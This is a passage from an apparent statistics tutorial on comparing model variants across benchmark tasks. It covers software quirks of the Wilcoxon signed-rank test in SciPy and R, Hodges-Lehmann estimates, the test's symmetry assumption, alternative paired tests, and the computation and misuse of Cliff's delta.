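| SciPy, current default | Dropped | Exact | 0.203 |
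| SciPy, an older default | Dropped | Normal approximation | 0.173 |
| R before version 4.6.0 | Dropped | Normal approximation with continuity correction | 0.193 |
| R 4.6 | Pratt's rule | Exact | 0.148 |

SciPy's `wilcoxon` function follows Wilcoxon's rule unless the user sets `zero_method="pratt"`. With no ties or zeros, it gives an exact p-value for up to 50 pairs. With any tie or zero, it tries every sign pattern if there are 13 pairs or fewer, and otherwise uses the normal approximation without a continuity correction. According to a comment in SciPy's source code, the limit is 13 because 13 pairs have 8,192 sign patterns, which is within the default maximum of 9,999 resamples.

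The limit counts the zeros, even though the test drops them. If Example 1 had two more tasks that both variants failed, it would have 14 pairs, and SciPy's p-value would fall from 0.203 to 0.173. This can change a conclusion. Suppose both variants score zero on nine of 14 tasks, and the new variant gains on the other five by five different amounts. The exact p-value is 0.0625, but SciPy's default is 0.043. Removing the zeros before calling the function fixes this as long as the remaining differences have no ties. For data with ties, SciPy 1.13 added an option, described in *ANN*, the announcement of a test release of that version, that calculates the p-value from sign patterns instead of the normal approximation. Users can choose how many random patterns to draw.

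Some older versions of SciPy used the normal approximation whenever a paired difference was zero, and an even earlier default gave exact p-values only for up to 25 pairs without ties. A paper should therefore state the program's version as well as its name.

In R, the `wilcox.test` function runs the test. The R Project (2025) announced in September 2025 that the function could calculate exact p-values when there are ties, and the change reached users in R 4.6.0, released on 24 April 2026 (Bengtsson, 2026). According to the function's manual page, *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, R gives an exact p-value by default with fewer than 50 pairs, and from version 4.6.0 it follows Pratt's rule for zeros when calculating exact p-values. The normal approximation, which R uses for larger samples, still drops zeros and will keep them from version 4.7.0. In R 4.6, the default rule for zeros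 therefore changes from Pratt's to Wilcoxon's when a benchmark has 50 tasks instead of 49.

R also has newer, optional corrections that make the normal approximation more accurate. The first version had a mistake in its formula, and *R 4.6.1 is released* (Dalgaard, 2026) lists it among the fixes of 24 June. Anyone who used these corrections in R 4.6.0 should rerun the test.

To protect against rounding errors, the R Project (2026) also changed the default in May 2026 so that `wilcox.test` compares differences to seven significant digits, and added a check for differences that are almost zero. The release notes for R 4.6.1 don't list this change, so users of that version should round the differences themselves or set `digits.rank = 7`.

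A simpler mistake is to leave out `paired = TRUE`. R then runs the rank-sum test, which ignores the pairing and gives a p-value of about 0.7 for Example 1. A reader can often spot this because the paper calls the test "Wilcoxon rank-sum" or "Mann-Whitney" even though its table has one score per variant on each task.

### The Hodges-Lehmann estimate

The Hodges-Lehmann estimate is the natural estimate of the gain to use with the signed-rank test. To compute it, the researcher averages every pair of differences, including each difference paired with itself, and then takes the median of these averages.

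The twelve differences in Example 1 give 12 × 13/2 = 78 averages. In sorted order, the 39th is 2 and the 40th is 2.5, so the estimate is +2.25 points. This is a little above the median difference of +1.5 and well below the mean gain of +5.5. Task 7 affects only the averages that include it, and the estimate would be the same if its gain were 95 points instead of 52.

Without the zero differences, there are 45 averages, and the 34 positive and 11 negative ones match the rank sums for gains and losses. The estimate is the amount we would have to subtract from every difference to make the two rank sums equal. If we subtract 2.25 from all twelve differences and rank them again, gains and losses each have a rank sum of 39.

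The zeros should stay in when calculating the estimate. Without them, the median of the 45 averages is +3.5, which is the typical gain on the tasks where the variants differ, not on the whole benchmark. When many tasks have a difference of zero, the gap between the estimates with and without the zeros can be much larger. If more than about 71% of the differences are zero, more than half of all the averages are zero, so the estimate is too.

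The same averages give a confidence interval, which contains every amount we could subtract from the differences without getting a significant result from the test. With 12 pairs, the largest significant loss sum is 13, so the researcher removes the 13 smallest and the 13 largest of the 78 averages. The remaining averages run from −1 to +6.5, so the interval is −1 to +6.5. The confidence level is about 96% instead of exactly 95% because rank sums change in whole steps. The interval uses all 12 pairs, although the test for zero used nine, because subtracting a nonzero amount from a zero difference makes it nonzero.

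The interval includes zero, which agrees with the p-value. Its upper end is much lower than that of the bootstrap interval for the mean gain, which ran from −0.5 to about +15, because task 7 has limited influence on it. With five pairs, even the full range from the smallest difference to the largest has a confidence level of only 93.75%. When R can't reach the requested level, it prints a warning and gives an interval with a lower one.

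In R, `conf.int = TRUE` adds the estimate and the interval to the output. SciPy's function returns neither, but computing both takes only a few lines of code. Another R function, `wsrTest`, returns a p-value, an estimate and an interval, and the last two differ from those of `wilcox.test` (Fay, *wsrTest function*). R-universe's *Package 'rankdifferencetest'* describes a bootstrap interval for the Hodges-Lehmann estimate. That interval doesn't come from the signed-rank test, so it can exclude zero when the test isn't significant, or include zero when it is.

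For unpaired data, `wilcox.test` instead reports the median of all the differences between a score from one group and a score from the other. The R manual warns that people often mistake this for the difference of medians. In Example 2 the difference of medians is 91 points, but the median of the 100 pairwise differences is only +1. Nearly half of these pairs compare two successful runs or two failed ones, whose scores differ by only a few points. Most of the other pairs are large gains or large losses, which partly offset one another.

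## What the Wilcoxon test shows when the differences are lopsided

In Example 1, the medians of the two variants are 29 points apart, yet the signed-rank test gives p = 0.20. These results are compatible because the test uses only the paired differences, not the medians of the two columns. Its null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero.

Papers often describe the test differently. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), a study of coding agents that can ask the user for missing details, introduces it as a test for a difference "between the medians of two related groups", but then states its hypotheses about the median of the paired differences. *FairLENS* (2024), a study of whether speech recognition for law enforcement treats some groups unfairly, states the symmetry hypothesis correctly but still takes a small p-value to mean that the two samples have different medians.

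The common description is wrong if it refers to the difference of medians. Suppose tasks 4 and 5 in Example 1 had been easier, so that both variants scored 80 points higher on each. The difference of medians would fall from 29 points to 1, but all twelve paired differences, and therefore the p-value, would stay the same. The difference of medians and the median difference can even have opposite signs. If the baseline scores 10, 50 and 60 on three tasks and the new variant scores 20, 40 and 70, the difference of medians is −10 and the median difference is +10.

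The Wilcoxon test is a test of the median difference only if the differences are symmetric around some value. That value is then both their median and their mean, and the test checks whether it is zero. Without symmetry, the test can give a small p-value even when the median difference is exactly zero. Suppose there are 31 tasks, with 15 losses of less than 5 points, 15 gains of more than 5 points and one tie. The median difference is 0, but the losses get the 15 lowest ranks because they are smaller than the gains, and p is about 0.02.

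When the differences are lopsided, the Wilcoxon test checks whether the sum of the differences on two randomly chosen tasks is positive more often than negative, or the reverse (Ammous, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2022, *The robusTest package*). The matching estimate is the Hodges-Lehmann estimate, which is the median of the averages of such pairs of differences. Even for this hypothesis the usual p-value is slightly off, because the formula for the variance of the rank sum also assumes symmetry. Ammous and colleagues provide a corrected version for R that estimates the variance from the data. It relies on a large sample, so it suits hundreds of tasks better than twelve.

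### The case for the test

Demšar did much to make the signed-rank test standard in machine learning. The main alternative was the paired t-test, which divides the mean difference by its standard error. Demšar doubted that a mean over unrelated data sets is worth testing, since a gain of two points may be easy to get on one data set and very hard on another. The signed-rank test assumes only that a larger difference should count for more. Demšar also argued that researchers usually want a method that does well on as many problems as possible, but one excellent result can raise the mean enough to make up for many poor ones.

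The other objections concern small samples. With fewer than about 30 data sets, the t-test requires roughly normal differences, and a single extreme difference inflates the standard error. If the 8-point loss on task 12 in Example 1 were an 8-point gain, variant B would win on eight tasks, lose on one and tie on three. The signed-rank test would give p = 0.02, but the t-test would give p = 0.13, because the 52-point gain on task 7 inflates the standard error. In the original data, raising that gain to 95 points would increase the t-test's p-value from 0.24 to 0.27, although the evidence for B would be stronger.

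Demšar then compared the tests on real results from seven learning algorithms and 40 data sets. For each pair of algorithms, a program drew ten data sets at random, ran the tests and repeated this 1,000 times. A setting controlled how strongly the draws favoured data sets on which one algorithm did better. The signed-rank test gave lower p-values than the t-test in almost every comparison and more often rejected the null hypothesis (p below 0.05). The sign test was much weaker than both.

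The t-test is more powerful than the signed-rank test when the differences are normal, so Demšar concluded that real differences between algorithms usually aren't normal. That is probably correct, but the experiment counted only rejections, because Demšar considered it pointless to measure error rates when the tests define "no difference" in different ways. Rejection counts can't show whether a test that rejects more often is better at detecting real improvements or is reacting to something other than an improvement. Demšar also doesn't mention symmetry when discussing the signed-rank test's assumptions.

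The signed-rank test also has an advantage in studies with many algorithms. A common procedure ranks all the algorithms on each data set and then compares the average ranks of each pair. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, show that the result for A and B then depends on which other algorithms are in the study. In their example, A scores 50 on ten data sets and 80 on ten others, and B does the reverse. Any direct test of A against B gives p = 1, but the ranking procedure gives a significant difference between them after three more algorithms are added. The signed-rank and sign tests avoid this because they use only the two algorithms' scores. Benavoli and colleagues recommend the signed-rank test if the differences are plausibly symmetric, and otherwise the sign test, which is less powerful but doesn't need symmetry.

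### The case against it

The sharpest criticism of the test comes from information retrieval, the field behind search engines. Researchers there compare two search systems on a set of topics, often about 50, and surveys of the field's main conferences found that about a quarter of papers used the signed-rank test. Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, argues that researchers in the field should not use it at all.

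Urbano reviewed 25 statistics textbooks. Eighteen say that non-parametric methods, which include the signed-rank test, make no assumptions, and about half don't mention that the signed-rank test assumes symmetrically distributed differences. Five say that the t-test needs normal scores, although what matters is the distribution of the mean difference. With many differences, that distribution is close to normal even if the individual differences are not. Only ten of the books discuss this. Someone who follows such a book, plots their scores and sees that they aren't normal will switch to the signed-rank test without knowing that it assumes symmetry.

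Urbano then simulated what happens when that assumption fails. One simulation used a lopsided distribution of differences whose mean is zero. Urbano drew 100,000 samples of each size, ran both tests at the 5% level and counted the rejections.

| Number of pairs | Signed-rank test | Paired t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 8.4% |
| 50 | 11.7% | 5.6% |
| 500 | 62.9% | 5.2% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 5.0% |

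With five pairs, the signed-rank test never rejects at the 5% level because its smallest possible p-value is 0.0625. As the number of pairs grows, the t-test's rejection rate approaches the intended 5%, while the signed-rank test's rate moves away from it.

Of the kinds of non-normality Urbano tried, only lopsidedness caused this. When the differences were symmetric but had several separate peaks, extreme values or only a few possible values, both tests' false positive rates stayed very close to 5% with 50 pairs or more. Unstable training can produce differences near −95, 0 and +95 between two equally good variants, as described earlier. This distribution is also symmetric, so both tests work well on it once there are enough tasks.

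To see how lopsided real differences are, Urbano calculated their skewness for 53,703 pairs of search systems from TREC, an international series of evaluations. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is zero for a symmetric distribution. The median absolute skewness was about 0.5, and one pair in ten was above 1.5. In simulations with 50 topics, the signed-rank test's Type I error rate was 6.1% at a skewness of 0.5, 14.1% at 1.5 and 31.6% at 3.

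Skewness also affects the t-test. At a skewness of 5, which only about one pair in a thousand reached, its error rate was 9.8% with 50 pairs and 18.9% with five. Urbano doesn't present the t-test as a universal solution and would prefer statistical models that account for several sources of variation together.

The twelve differences in Example 1 have a skewness of 2.6, mostly because of task 7. That is close to 3.0, the largest skewness twelve numbers can have.

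### The average gain and the typical gain

Urbano's null hypothesis is that the mean difference is zero, so every rejection in the simulations counts as an error. Whether a researcher should also count a rejection as an error depends on what they are claiming.

Suppose a new training method gains about 5 points on nine tasks in ten and loses about 45 on the tenth. Its mean gain over all such tasks is zero, but its median gain is +5, and with 50 tasks the signed-rank test rejects the null hypothesis about 98% of the time. Those rejections correctly show that the method helps on a typical task, but they are false alarms for a researcher who wants to know how many more questions it will answer correctly overall. That researcher would be wrong to report that the new method is "significantly better".

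Demšar is closer to the second researcher, because he thought an average over unrelated data sets had little meaning. Urbano is closer to the first, because information retrieval researchers compare systems by their average score over topics. Accuracies on language-model benchmarks can fit either view. An average over 57 school subjects in one exam format is meaningful, but an average over a coding test, a reading test and a trivia test is harder to interpret.

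Urbano cites two simulation studies by Parapar and colleagues, from 2020 and 2021, that reached the opposite conclusion because the signed-rank test kept its nominal error rate. Parapar and colleagues also argued for choosing the most powerful test even if its error rate is slightly too high. Urbano suggests that the test may have kept its error rate because these studies generated both systems' scores independently from the same model. Swapping the systems' labels then doesn't change the distribution of their differences, so that distribution is automatically symmetric. This explanation fits how the test works.

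This also means that the two sides simulated different kinds of "no difference". In the studies by Parapar and colleagues, the systems were interchangeable, while in Urbano's they could differ on nearly every topic as long as the gains and losses balanced on average. The signed-rank test is valid when the systems are interchangeable, however lopsided the accuracies themselves are. If a researcher changes something that has no effect on training, such as the name of a log file, the test will give a false positive at most 5% of the time. But a small p-value then supports only the claim that the variants differ in some way. To claim that the new one is better, the researcher has to say whether that means on average or on most tasks, and check the differences.

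### Thousands of items and a dozen tasks

Urbano's simulations cover 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 pairs, but most comparisons across tasks have between 6 and 30. A simple approximation fills the gap. Let q be the probability that two randomly drawn differences have a positive sum, which is one half if the differences are symmetric around zero. With n pairs, the rank sum lies on average about

(q − 0.5) × √(3n)

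standard deviations from the value that the null hypothesis predicts. The factor q − 0.5 stays the same as the sample grows, so even a tiny asymmetry eventually produces a rejection.

With q = 0.524, the formula gives rejection rates of about 6%, 15% and 84% for 50, 500 and 5,000 pairs, close to Urbano's figures of 6.1%, 15.6% and 84.1% for a skewness of 0.5. For twelve pairs the formula gives 5%, so this much skewness barely affects a comparison of a dozen tasks.

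A dozen tasks are not safe in general, however. In the example of the method that collapses on one task in ten, the signed-rank test wrongly rejects about 66% of the time with twelve tasks. The t-test wrongly rejects about 28% of the time, because that is how often a sample of twelve contains no collapse and shows only small, consistent gains. With 50 tasks, the t-test's rate drops to about 12%, while the signed-rank test's rises to 98%. No test can account for a kind of failure that is missing from the sample, so with few tasks, choosing between these two tests matters less than including the tasks on which the method might fail.

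The choice matters most in comparisons over thousands of items, but only if the items have graded scores, such as partial credit or the share of 20 attempts that succeeded. If each item is either right or wrong, the difference between two models on an item can only be −1, 0 or +1. A mean of zero then requires equal numbers of +1 and −1, which makes the distribution symmetric, so Urbano's objection doesn't apply. All the non-zero differences also have the same size, so the signed-rank test only compares the number of items that only the first model got right with the number that only the second did.

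The usual test for that comparison is McNemar's. If these two counts are b and c, Williams gives the statistic as

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

which must exceed 3.84 for significance at the 5% level. The −1 is a continuity correction. In the Danish-English comparison described earlier, b and c were 198 and 159, which gives 4.04. Items that both models got right or both got wrong don't matter.

Two accuracies are not enough to run McNemar's test. On task 8 of Example 1, the variants score 71% and 73%. If the task had 1,000 questions, b and c would differ by 20. They could be 60 and 40, which gives p = 0.06, or 30 and 10, which gives p = 0.003. Others can run the test if researchers publish each model's result on every question.

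*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), a study of model rankings on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, fits this account. It uses the answers of 15 language models to 100 questions from each of 57 subjects, with each question asked in 100 different wordings. Neuhof and Benjamini compared every pair of models with a paired t-test and used the results to calculate an interval for each model's rank. They then replaced the t-test with the signed-rank test.

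The choice of test affected the intervals only when the 57 subjects were the observations. It made no difference when each of the 570,000 combinations of question and wording counted as one observation, because each answer is then marked right or wrong and the two tests should agree. It also made no difference when the 100 wordings were the observations, each with an accuracy averaged over all subjects. A model can be much better than another at law and only slightly better at everything else, so the differences between two models on each subject are probably the most lopsided of the three. They are also the relevant ones for predicting performance on a new subject. When Neuhof and Benjamini counted each answer separately, every model had only one possible rank, but with subjects as observations, three models could each have been fourth.

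### Other paired tests on Example 1

Several other tests suit a table with one difference per task. On Example 1, they agree that the evidence for variant B is weak.

| Test | Null hypothesis | p for Example 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-rank test | The differences are symmetric around zero | 0.20 |
| Sign test, ties dropped | A gain is as likely as a loss | 0.18 |
| Sign test, ties split evenly | A gain is as likely as a loss | 0.23 |
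| Paired t-test | The mean difference is zero | 0.24 |
| Sign-flip test on the mean | The differences are symmetric around zero | 0.19 |

In the sign test, B has seven gains and two losses. Nine fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly 18% of the time, so p is 0.18. Demšar prefers to split ties evenly between the two variants, because ties are evidence that the variants are equal, and to drop one tie if their number is odd. With three ties, this gives B eight wins out of eleven and raises p to 0.23. With few tasks, it is hard to reach significance, but the sign test makes the fewest assumptions. It also gives a confidence interval for the median difference. With twelve tasks, the 96% interval runs from the third-smallest difference to the third-largest, here 0 to +6 points.

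Demšar argues that a sign test becomes less reliable when researchers count only the tasks on which the difference is significant by itself, as they sometimes do to try to strengthen the test. If one algorithm beat another on all of 1,000 data sets, but never by a significant margin, the wins together would be overwhelming evidence that it is better, yet the stricter count would include none of them.

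The paired t-test on Example 1 divides the mean gain of 5.5 points by its standard error of 4.4, which gives t = 1.25 and p = 0.24. The 95% confidence interval for the mean gain runs from −4.2 to +15.2 points. This interval is symmetric about the mean even though the differences are lopsided. The bootstrap interval over tasks ran from −0.5 to about +15, so its upper end is similar but its lower end is much higher. With twelve tasks, neither interval is very reliable.

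The sign-flip test is a permutation test for paired data. It works like the signed-rank test but uses the differences themselves instead of their ranks. It counts the sign combinations that put the mean at least as far from zero as the observed mean. In Example 1, 98 of the 512 combinations do, so p = 0.19.

Like the signed-rank test, the sign-flip test gives exact p-values only if the differences are symmetric. But its statistic is the mean, which is centred on zero whenever the true mean difference is zero, even if the differences are lopsided. With many pairs, it should therefore behave much like the t-test. Urbano reports that simulations with search data generally support permutation and bootstrap tests, but adds that nobody has tested them against controlled levels of skewness. For a claim about average accuracy over a dozen tasks, the sign-flip test is a good alternative to the t-test,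 because it doesn't need normal differences and a single extreme gain can't raise its p-value by inflating the standard error.

#### The Bayesian signed-rank test

In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) write that the signed-rank test is miscalibrated if the differences are not symmetric, and that researchers in practice don't check. Demšar, one of the co-authors, had recommended the test ten years earlier. The paper recommends comparing models with Bayesian tests, which give probabilities for the hypotheses themselves, and giving up p-values altogether.

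Their Bayesian version doesn't assume symmetry. It treats two variants as practically equivalent if they differ by less than a margin chosen in advance, which they set at one percentage point of accuracy. For Example 1, it works like this:

1. Add one artificial difference of zero, with half the expected weight of a real one. This is the prior, the test's starting assumption.
2. Give every difference a random weight, so that the weights add up to 1. Each set of weights is one guess about how common such differences are among all possible tasks.
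3. Take every pair of differences, including each with itself, and average them. Using the weights, add up the share of pairs whose average is above +1 point, the share below −1 point and the share in between.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often each of the three shares is the largest.

In Example 1, an average of 57% of pairs favour variant B, 17% favour the baseline and 26% favour practical equivalence. B's share is the largest in about 90% of the repetitions. Benavoli and colleagues suggest requiring 95% for a decision, so this test is also inconclusive.

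The Bayesian test is most useful when the ordinary test is misleading about the size of a difference. Benavoli and colleagues compared five learning algorithms on 54 data sets. For two nearly identical versions of a decision-tree program, the signed-rank test gave p < 0.001, but the Bayesian test gave a probability of essentially 100% that they were practically equivalent. For two other algorithms, p was 0.65 and the Bayesian probability of practical equivalence was 96%. The drawback is that the researcher has to choose a margin for practical equivalence and a prior, although moving the prior's artificial difference from zero to either extreme hardly changed the results.

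### Why a normality test is a poor way to choose

When the differences are not symmetric, the signed-rank test is no longer a test of average accuracy. Many researchers use it whenever a normality test rejects, and use the t-test otherwise. Neuhof and Benjamini similarly suggest a test such as the signed-rank test for differences that are not normal "or even symmetric", although they rank the models by average accuracy.

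With few tasks, a normality test rarely detects a problem, and Demšar pointed out that this is when the t-test needs normal differences. With many items, the normality test nearly always rejects, because accuracies are bounded and take only certain values, but by then the t-test no longer needs normal differences. Lopsided differences are also the most obvious sign of non-normality, so researchers who check normality first end up using the signed-rank test when its p-value is hardest to interpret.

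Testing for symmetry doesn't solve the problem, because failing to reject symmetry doesn't prove it. Benavoli and colleagues decided against such a test for this reason, and because it would require a further correction for multiple testing.

It is better to choose the test to fit the claim, before seeing the results. The t-test or the sign-flip test suits a claim about average accuracy. The signed-rank test with the Hodges-Lehmann estimate suits a claim about the typical task, or the sign test if the differences are likely to be very lopsided. McNemar's test suits items that are simply right or wrong. The paper should always plot the differences, since a reader who can see task 7 in Example 1 will understand the result better than one who has only a p-value. It is a warning sign when a published paper says that the researchers used Wilcoxon's test because the data were not normal, and then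 claims that the new model has higher average accuracy.

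## Computing and reading Cliff's delta

Papers that report a Wilcoxon test usually give Cliff's delta as the effect size next to the p-value. Norman Cliff, a psychologist, proposed it in 1993 to answer a question about order: if we draw one score at random from each of two groups, how much more often does the first group's score win than lose? Feng and Cliff (2004), in *Monte Carlo Evaluation of Ordinal d with Improved Confidence Interval*, define it as

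δ = Pr(x₁ > x₂) − Pr(x₁ < x₂),

where x₁ is a random score from the first group and x₂ a random score from the second. To estimate it, the researcher compares every score in one group with every score in the other:

δ = (wins − losses) / (n₁ × n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of scores. Ties count only in the denominator. A delta of 1 means that every score in the first group beats every score in the second, −1 means the reverse, and 0 means that wins and losses balance. Swapping the groups flips the sign. Kitchenham and Madeyski, in the supplement to *Recommendations for Analysing and Meta-Analysing Small Sample Size Software Engineering Experiments*, point out that papers seldom mark the direction. Here a positive delta favours the new variant.

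### Counting the cross-pairs

Example 1 has 12 × 12 = 144 cross-pairs. Variant B's 97% on task 11 beats all twelve baseline scores. Each of B's three zeros ties with the baseline's four zeros and loses to its other eight scores. In total, B has 72 wins, 59 losses and 13 ties, so δ = (72 − 59)/144 = 0.09.

Example 2 has 100 cross-pairs, with 58 wins, 35 losses and 7 ties for the new variant, so δ = (58 − 35)/100 = 0.23. Grouping these pairs by whether each run succeeded or failed shows how each group contributes to δ.

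| | Six failed baseline runs | Four successful baseline runs |
|---|---|---|
| Six successful new runs | 36 wins | 11 wins, 10 losses, 3 ties |
| Four failed new runs | 11 wins, 9 losses, 4 ties | 16 losses |

A successful run always beats a failed one, so the new variant gets 36 wins and 16 losses from pairs of one success and one failure. The net 20 wins out of 100 pairs equal the gap between the success rates, 60% and 40%. This holds whenever the two clusters don't overlap, because p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q for any success rates p and q. The other 48 pairs compare two successes or two failures and add a net 3 wins. For data with two such clusters, delta is therefore the gap in success rates plus a contribution from small differences within the clusters.

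Delta contains the same information as the rank-sum statistic U, which counts a win as 1 and a tie as one half. In Example 2, U = 58 + 3.5 = 61.5. Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the measure A that Vargha and Delaney proposed in 2000, the probability that a random score from one group beats a random score from the other, with ties split evenly. Here A is 0.615, and the conversion is

δ = 2A − 1 = 2U/(n₁n₂) − 1.

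A reader can therefore calculate delta from any paper that reports U and the two sample sizes. Some programs print only the smaller of the two possible U values, here 38.5. This gives a delta of −0.23, but the reader has to find the sign elsewhere in the paper. Metsämuuronen shows that delta and A are both special cases of Somers' D, an older measure of correlation between ordered variables.

### What delta ignores

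Delta depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. Feng and Cliff count this as an advantage. With accuracies, researchers don't have to decide whether going from 90% to 99% is a bigger improvement than going from 50% to 59%. For the same reason, delta can't distinguish a useful gain from a trivial one.

The accuracies of the 500 image classifiers that Picard trained had a standard deviation of 0.20 points across seeds. If a new recipe raised their average accuracy by 0.20 points, delta would be about 0.52. In Example 2, the new variant's average accuracy is 19 points higher, but delta is only 0.23. Delta measures the gap relative to the variation between runs, which is small for the classifiers and large in Example 2.

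Small differences within a cluster can also inflate delta. Suppose all six successful runs of the new variant in Example 2 had scored 99%. Their average would rise by less than three points and the success rates would stay the same, but all 24 pairs of successful runs would be wins for the new variant, and delta would rise from 0.23 to 0.46.

Ties at zero have the opposite effect. Suppose that 80% of the scores of both variants are zero, and that every non-zero score of the new variant is higher than every non-zero score of the baseline. Then 64% of all pairs are ties at zero. In another 32%, one score is zero and the other isn't, and these pairs split evenly between wins and losses. The remaining 4% are wins for the new variant, so delta is 0.04. If both variants have the same share s of non-zero scores, delta can't exceed s². With half the scores at zero, it can't exceed 0.25, however large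 the gains are.

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) measures how often AI models recommend particular brands when asked the same question repeatedly, and many of the counts are zero. It uses delta because Cohen's d is misleading for such lopsided counts. That is a good reason to prefer delta, but a small delta on zero-heavy data may still hide a large effect among the non-zero scores. Some measures drop the tied pairs and divide by wins plus losses. In the case above, this gives 0.11 instead of 0.04, which is still small because most of the remaining pairs include one zero. Reporting the share of non-zero scores for each variant and then comparing the non-zero scores separately is more informative.

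### A paired test with an unpaired effect size

The most common mismatch is reporting Cliff's delta with a signed-rank test. The test compares variants A and B on the same task, while delta compares B's score on each task with A's scores on all the tasks, most of which are easier or harder than that task.

Suppose a baseline scores 0, 10, 20, ..., 90% on ten tasks, and a new variant gains one point on each. The variant wins every task, and the exact signed-rank p-value is 2/1,024, or 0.002. But Cliff's delta compares each variant score with all ten baseline scores, so the variant's 21% on the third task is below the baseline's scores on the fourth task and every later one. The variant wins 55 of the 100 comparisons and loses 45, so delta is 0.10, which many papers would call "negligible". A gain of nine points on every task would also give 0.10, because the order of the scores would be the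 same.

In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) trained a small language model on Dutch literary works, then applied a method that makes a model forget some of its training material. An AI judge scored how closely the output resembled the originals. They used the signed-rank test to compare the scores for the same prompts before and after forgetting. They name Cliff's delta as the effect size for both this test and the unpaired rank-sum test. If the prompts differ a lot in how much imitation they provoke, the standard delta will understate a consistent reduction in resemblance.

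#### Hand's paradox

Delta can favour the variant that loses on most tasks. Suppose A scores 20, 40, 60 and 10 on four tasks, and B scores 19, 39, 59 and 70. A wins on three of the four tasks. Of the 16 cross-pairs, B wins 10 and loses 6, so delta is 0.25 in B's favour.

The fourth task causes this reversal. B's 70 is higher than all four of A's scores, and A's 10 is lower than all four of B's, so the seven cross-pairs that include either score favour B. Of the other nine, B wins three and loses six.

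Statisticians call this Hand's paradox, after David Hand, who discussed it for medical treatments in 1992. A drug can look better when we compare random patients from two groups, even though most patients would do better on the other drug. Researchers usually can't check for this in a drug trial, where each patient takes only one drug, but they can in a table of two models' scores on the same tasks.

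#### Effect sizes for paired scores

The signed-rank test has its own effect size, the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation. It is the rank sum of the gains minus the rank sum of the losses, divided by the total:

r = (34 − 11)/45 = 23/45 = 0.51 for Example 1.

The matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation is 1 if every non-zero difference is a gain and 0 if the rank sums of the gains and losses are equal. Its absolute value is 1 − 4W/(n(n + 1)), where W is the smaller rank sum and n is the number of non-zero differences.

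A simpler paired measure is the share of tasks won minus the share lost. For Example 1 it is (7 − 2)/12 = 5/12, or 0.42. Meissel and Yao (2024), in *Using Cliff's Delta as a Non-Parametric Effect Size Measure*, describe it as a "within-person" version of delta and attribute it to Cliff's 1996 book. A paper reporting "Cliff's delta" for paired data could therefore mean either version, but a reader can often tell which from the value. With n tasks, the within-task version is a whole number divided by n, and the ordinary version is a whole number divided by n². With 12 tasks, a reported 0.42 matches 5/12, while 0.09 matches 13/144 but no whole number of twelfths, so it must be the ordinary version.

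The three measures can differ in size and even in sign.

| Data | Cliff's delta | Rank-biserial | Wins minus losses | Mean gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.42 | +5.5 |
| Ten tasks, one point gained on each | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.0 |
| Four tasks, Hand's paradox | 0.25 | −0.20 | −0.50 | +14.25 |

Meissel and Yao argue for using the ordinary delta even on paired data. They work in education, where a typical question is how much a class has improved over a year. Matched comparisons tend to give larger effect sizes, and Meissel and Yao see no general justification for making an effect look bigger because the same pupils took both tests. This is reasonable for pupils, because the spread of ability in a class is a natural scale for measuring progress. But the spread of difficulty across benchmark tasks depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. Adding a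 few very easy and very hard tasks would shrink delta without changing how the variants compare on the original ones.

They are right that the paired measures can exaggerate the size of a gain, though. The one-point gain in the table has a rank-biserial correlation of 1, the maximum, and the correlation would still be 1 if the gain were a hundredth of a point. A paired effect size should therefore be reported with a gain in percentage points, such as the Hodges-Lehmann estimate or the mean difference.

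Heltweg, Schwarz and Riehle (2025), in *Can a Domain-Specific Language Improve Program Structure Comprehension of Data Pipelines?*, use an effect size that matches their test. Each of 57 students read one program in Python and one in Jayvee, a language designed for data processing, and reconstructed the steps of each. The students were more often correct with Jayvee (p = 0.002), and the rank-biserial correlation was 0.55. They also report an A of 0.67, equivalent to a delta of 0.34. The smaller rank sum was 183, which together with the correlation implies about 40 non-zero differences. About 17 of the 57 students therefore did equally well with both languages, which can't be seen from the p-value or the correlation alone.

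Like the signed-rank test, the rank-biserial correlation ignores ties. If both variants in Example 1 scored zero on 100 tasks rather than on three, the correlation would still be 0.51, but wins minus losses would fall to 0.05 and delta to 0.01. Reports should therefore give the numbers of wins, losses and ties alongside both the correlation and the p-value.

Cliff's delta is the right measure for independent runs on one task, as in Example 2, where it estimates how much more often a fresh run of the new recipe would beat a fresh run of the old one than lose to it. For scores paired by task, the rank-biserial correlation is the effect size to report with the signed-rank test, and wins minus losses is the one to report with the sign test or with a claim about how many tasks improved.

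### Where "small", "medium" and "large" come from

Many papers call a delta below 0.147 "negligible", below 0.33 "small", below 0.474 "medium", and anything higher "large". *Automatic Assistance to Reduce Information Overload during Software Issue Report Understanding* (2026), a study of a tool that helps programmers read bug reports, uses these cut-offs, as does *The Dice Roll Method*. Torchiano writes in the manual page for *cliff.delta*, a popular R function, that the function assigns these labels automatically, and credits the thresholds to a 2006 conference paper by Romano and colleagues.

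The odd-looking numbers come from Cohen's d, the mean difference in standard deviations. Jacob Cohen suggested calling d = 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cohen also calculated how little two normal curves overlap at each value of d, using a measure called U₁. It is the share of the combined area under both curves that they don't have in common. Walker (2005), in *Bias Affiliated With Two Variants Of Cohen's d When Determining U1*, gives the formula as

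U₁ = (2P − 1)/P,

where P is the share of a normal curve that lies below d/2 standard deviations above its mean. For d = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, U₁ is 14.7%, 33.0% and 47.4%, the same numbers as the cut-offs for delta. Meissel and Yao describe this step explicitly: following Romano and colleagues, they treat delta as a percentage of non-overlap and use it as a "bridge" to Cohen's d.

The bridge is a mistake, because delta isn't a measure of non-overlap. In the earlier example of one variant that always scores 48% and another that scores 0% or 95% with equal probability, the scores don't overlap at all, but delta is 0. Even for two normal curves with equal spread, the correct conversion is

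δ = 2Φ(d/√2) − 1,

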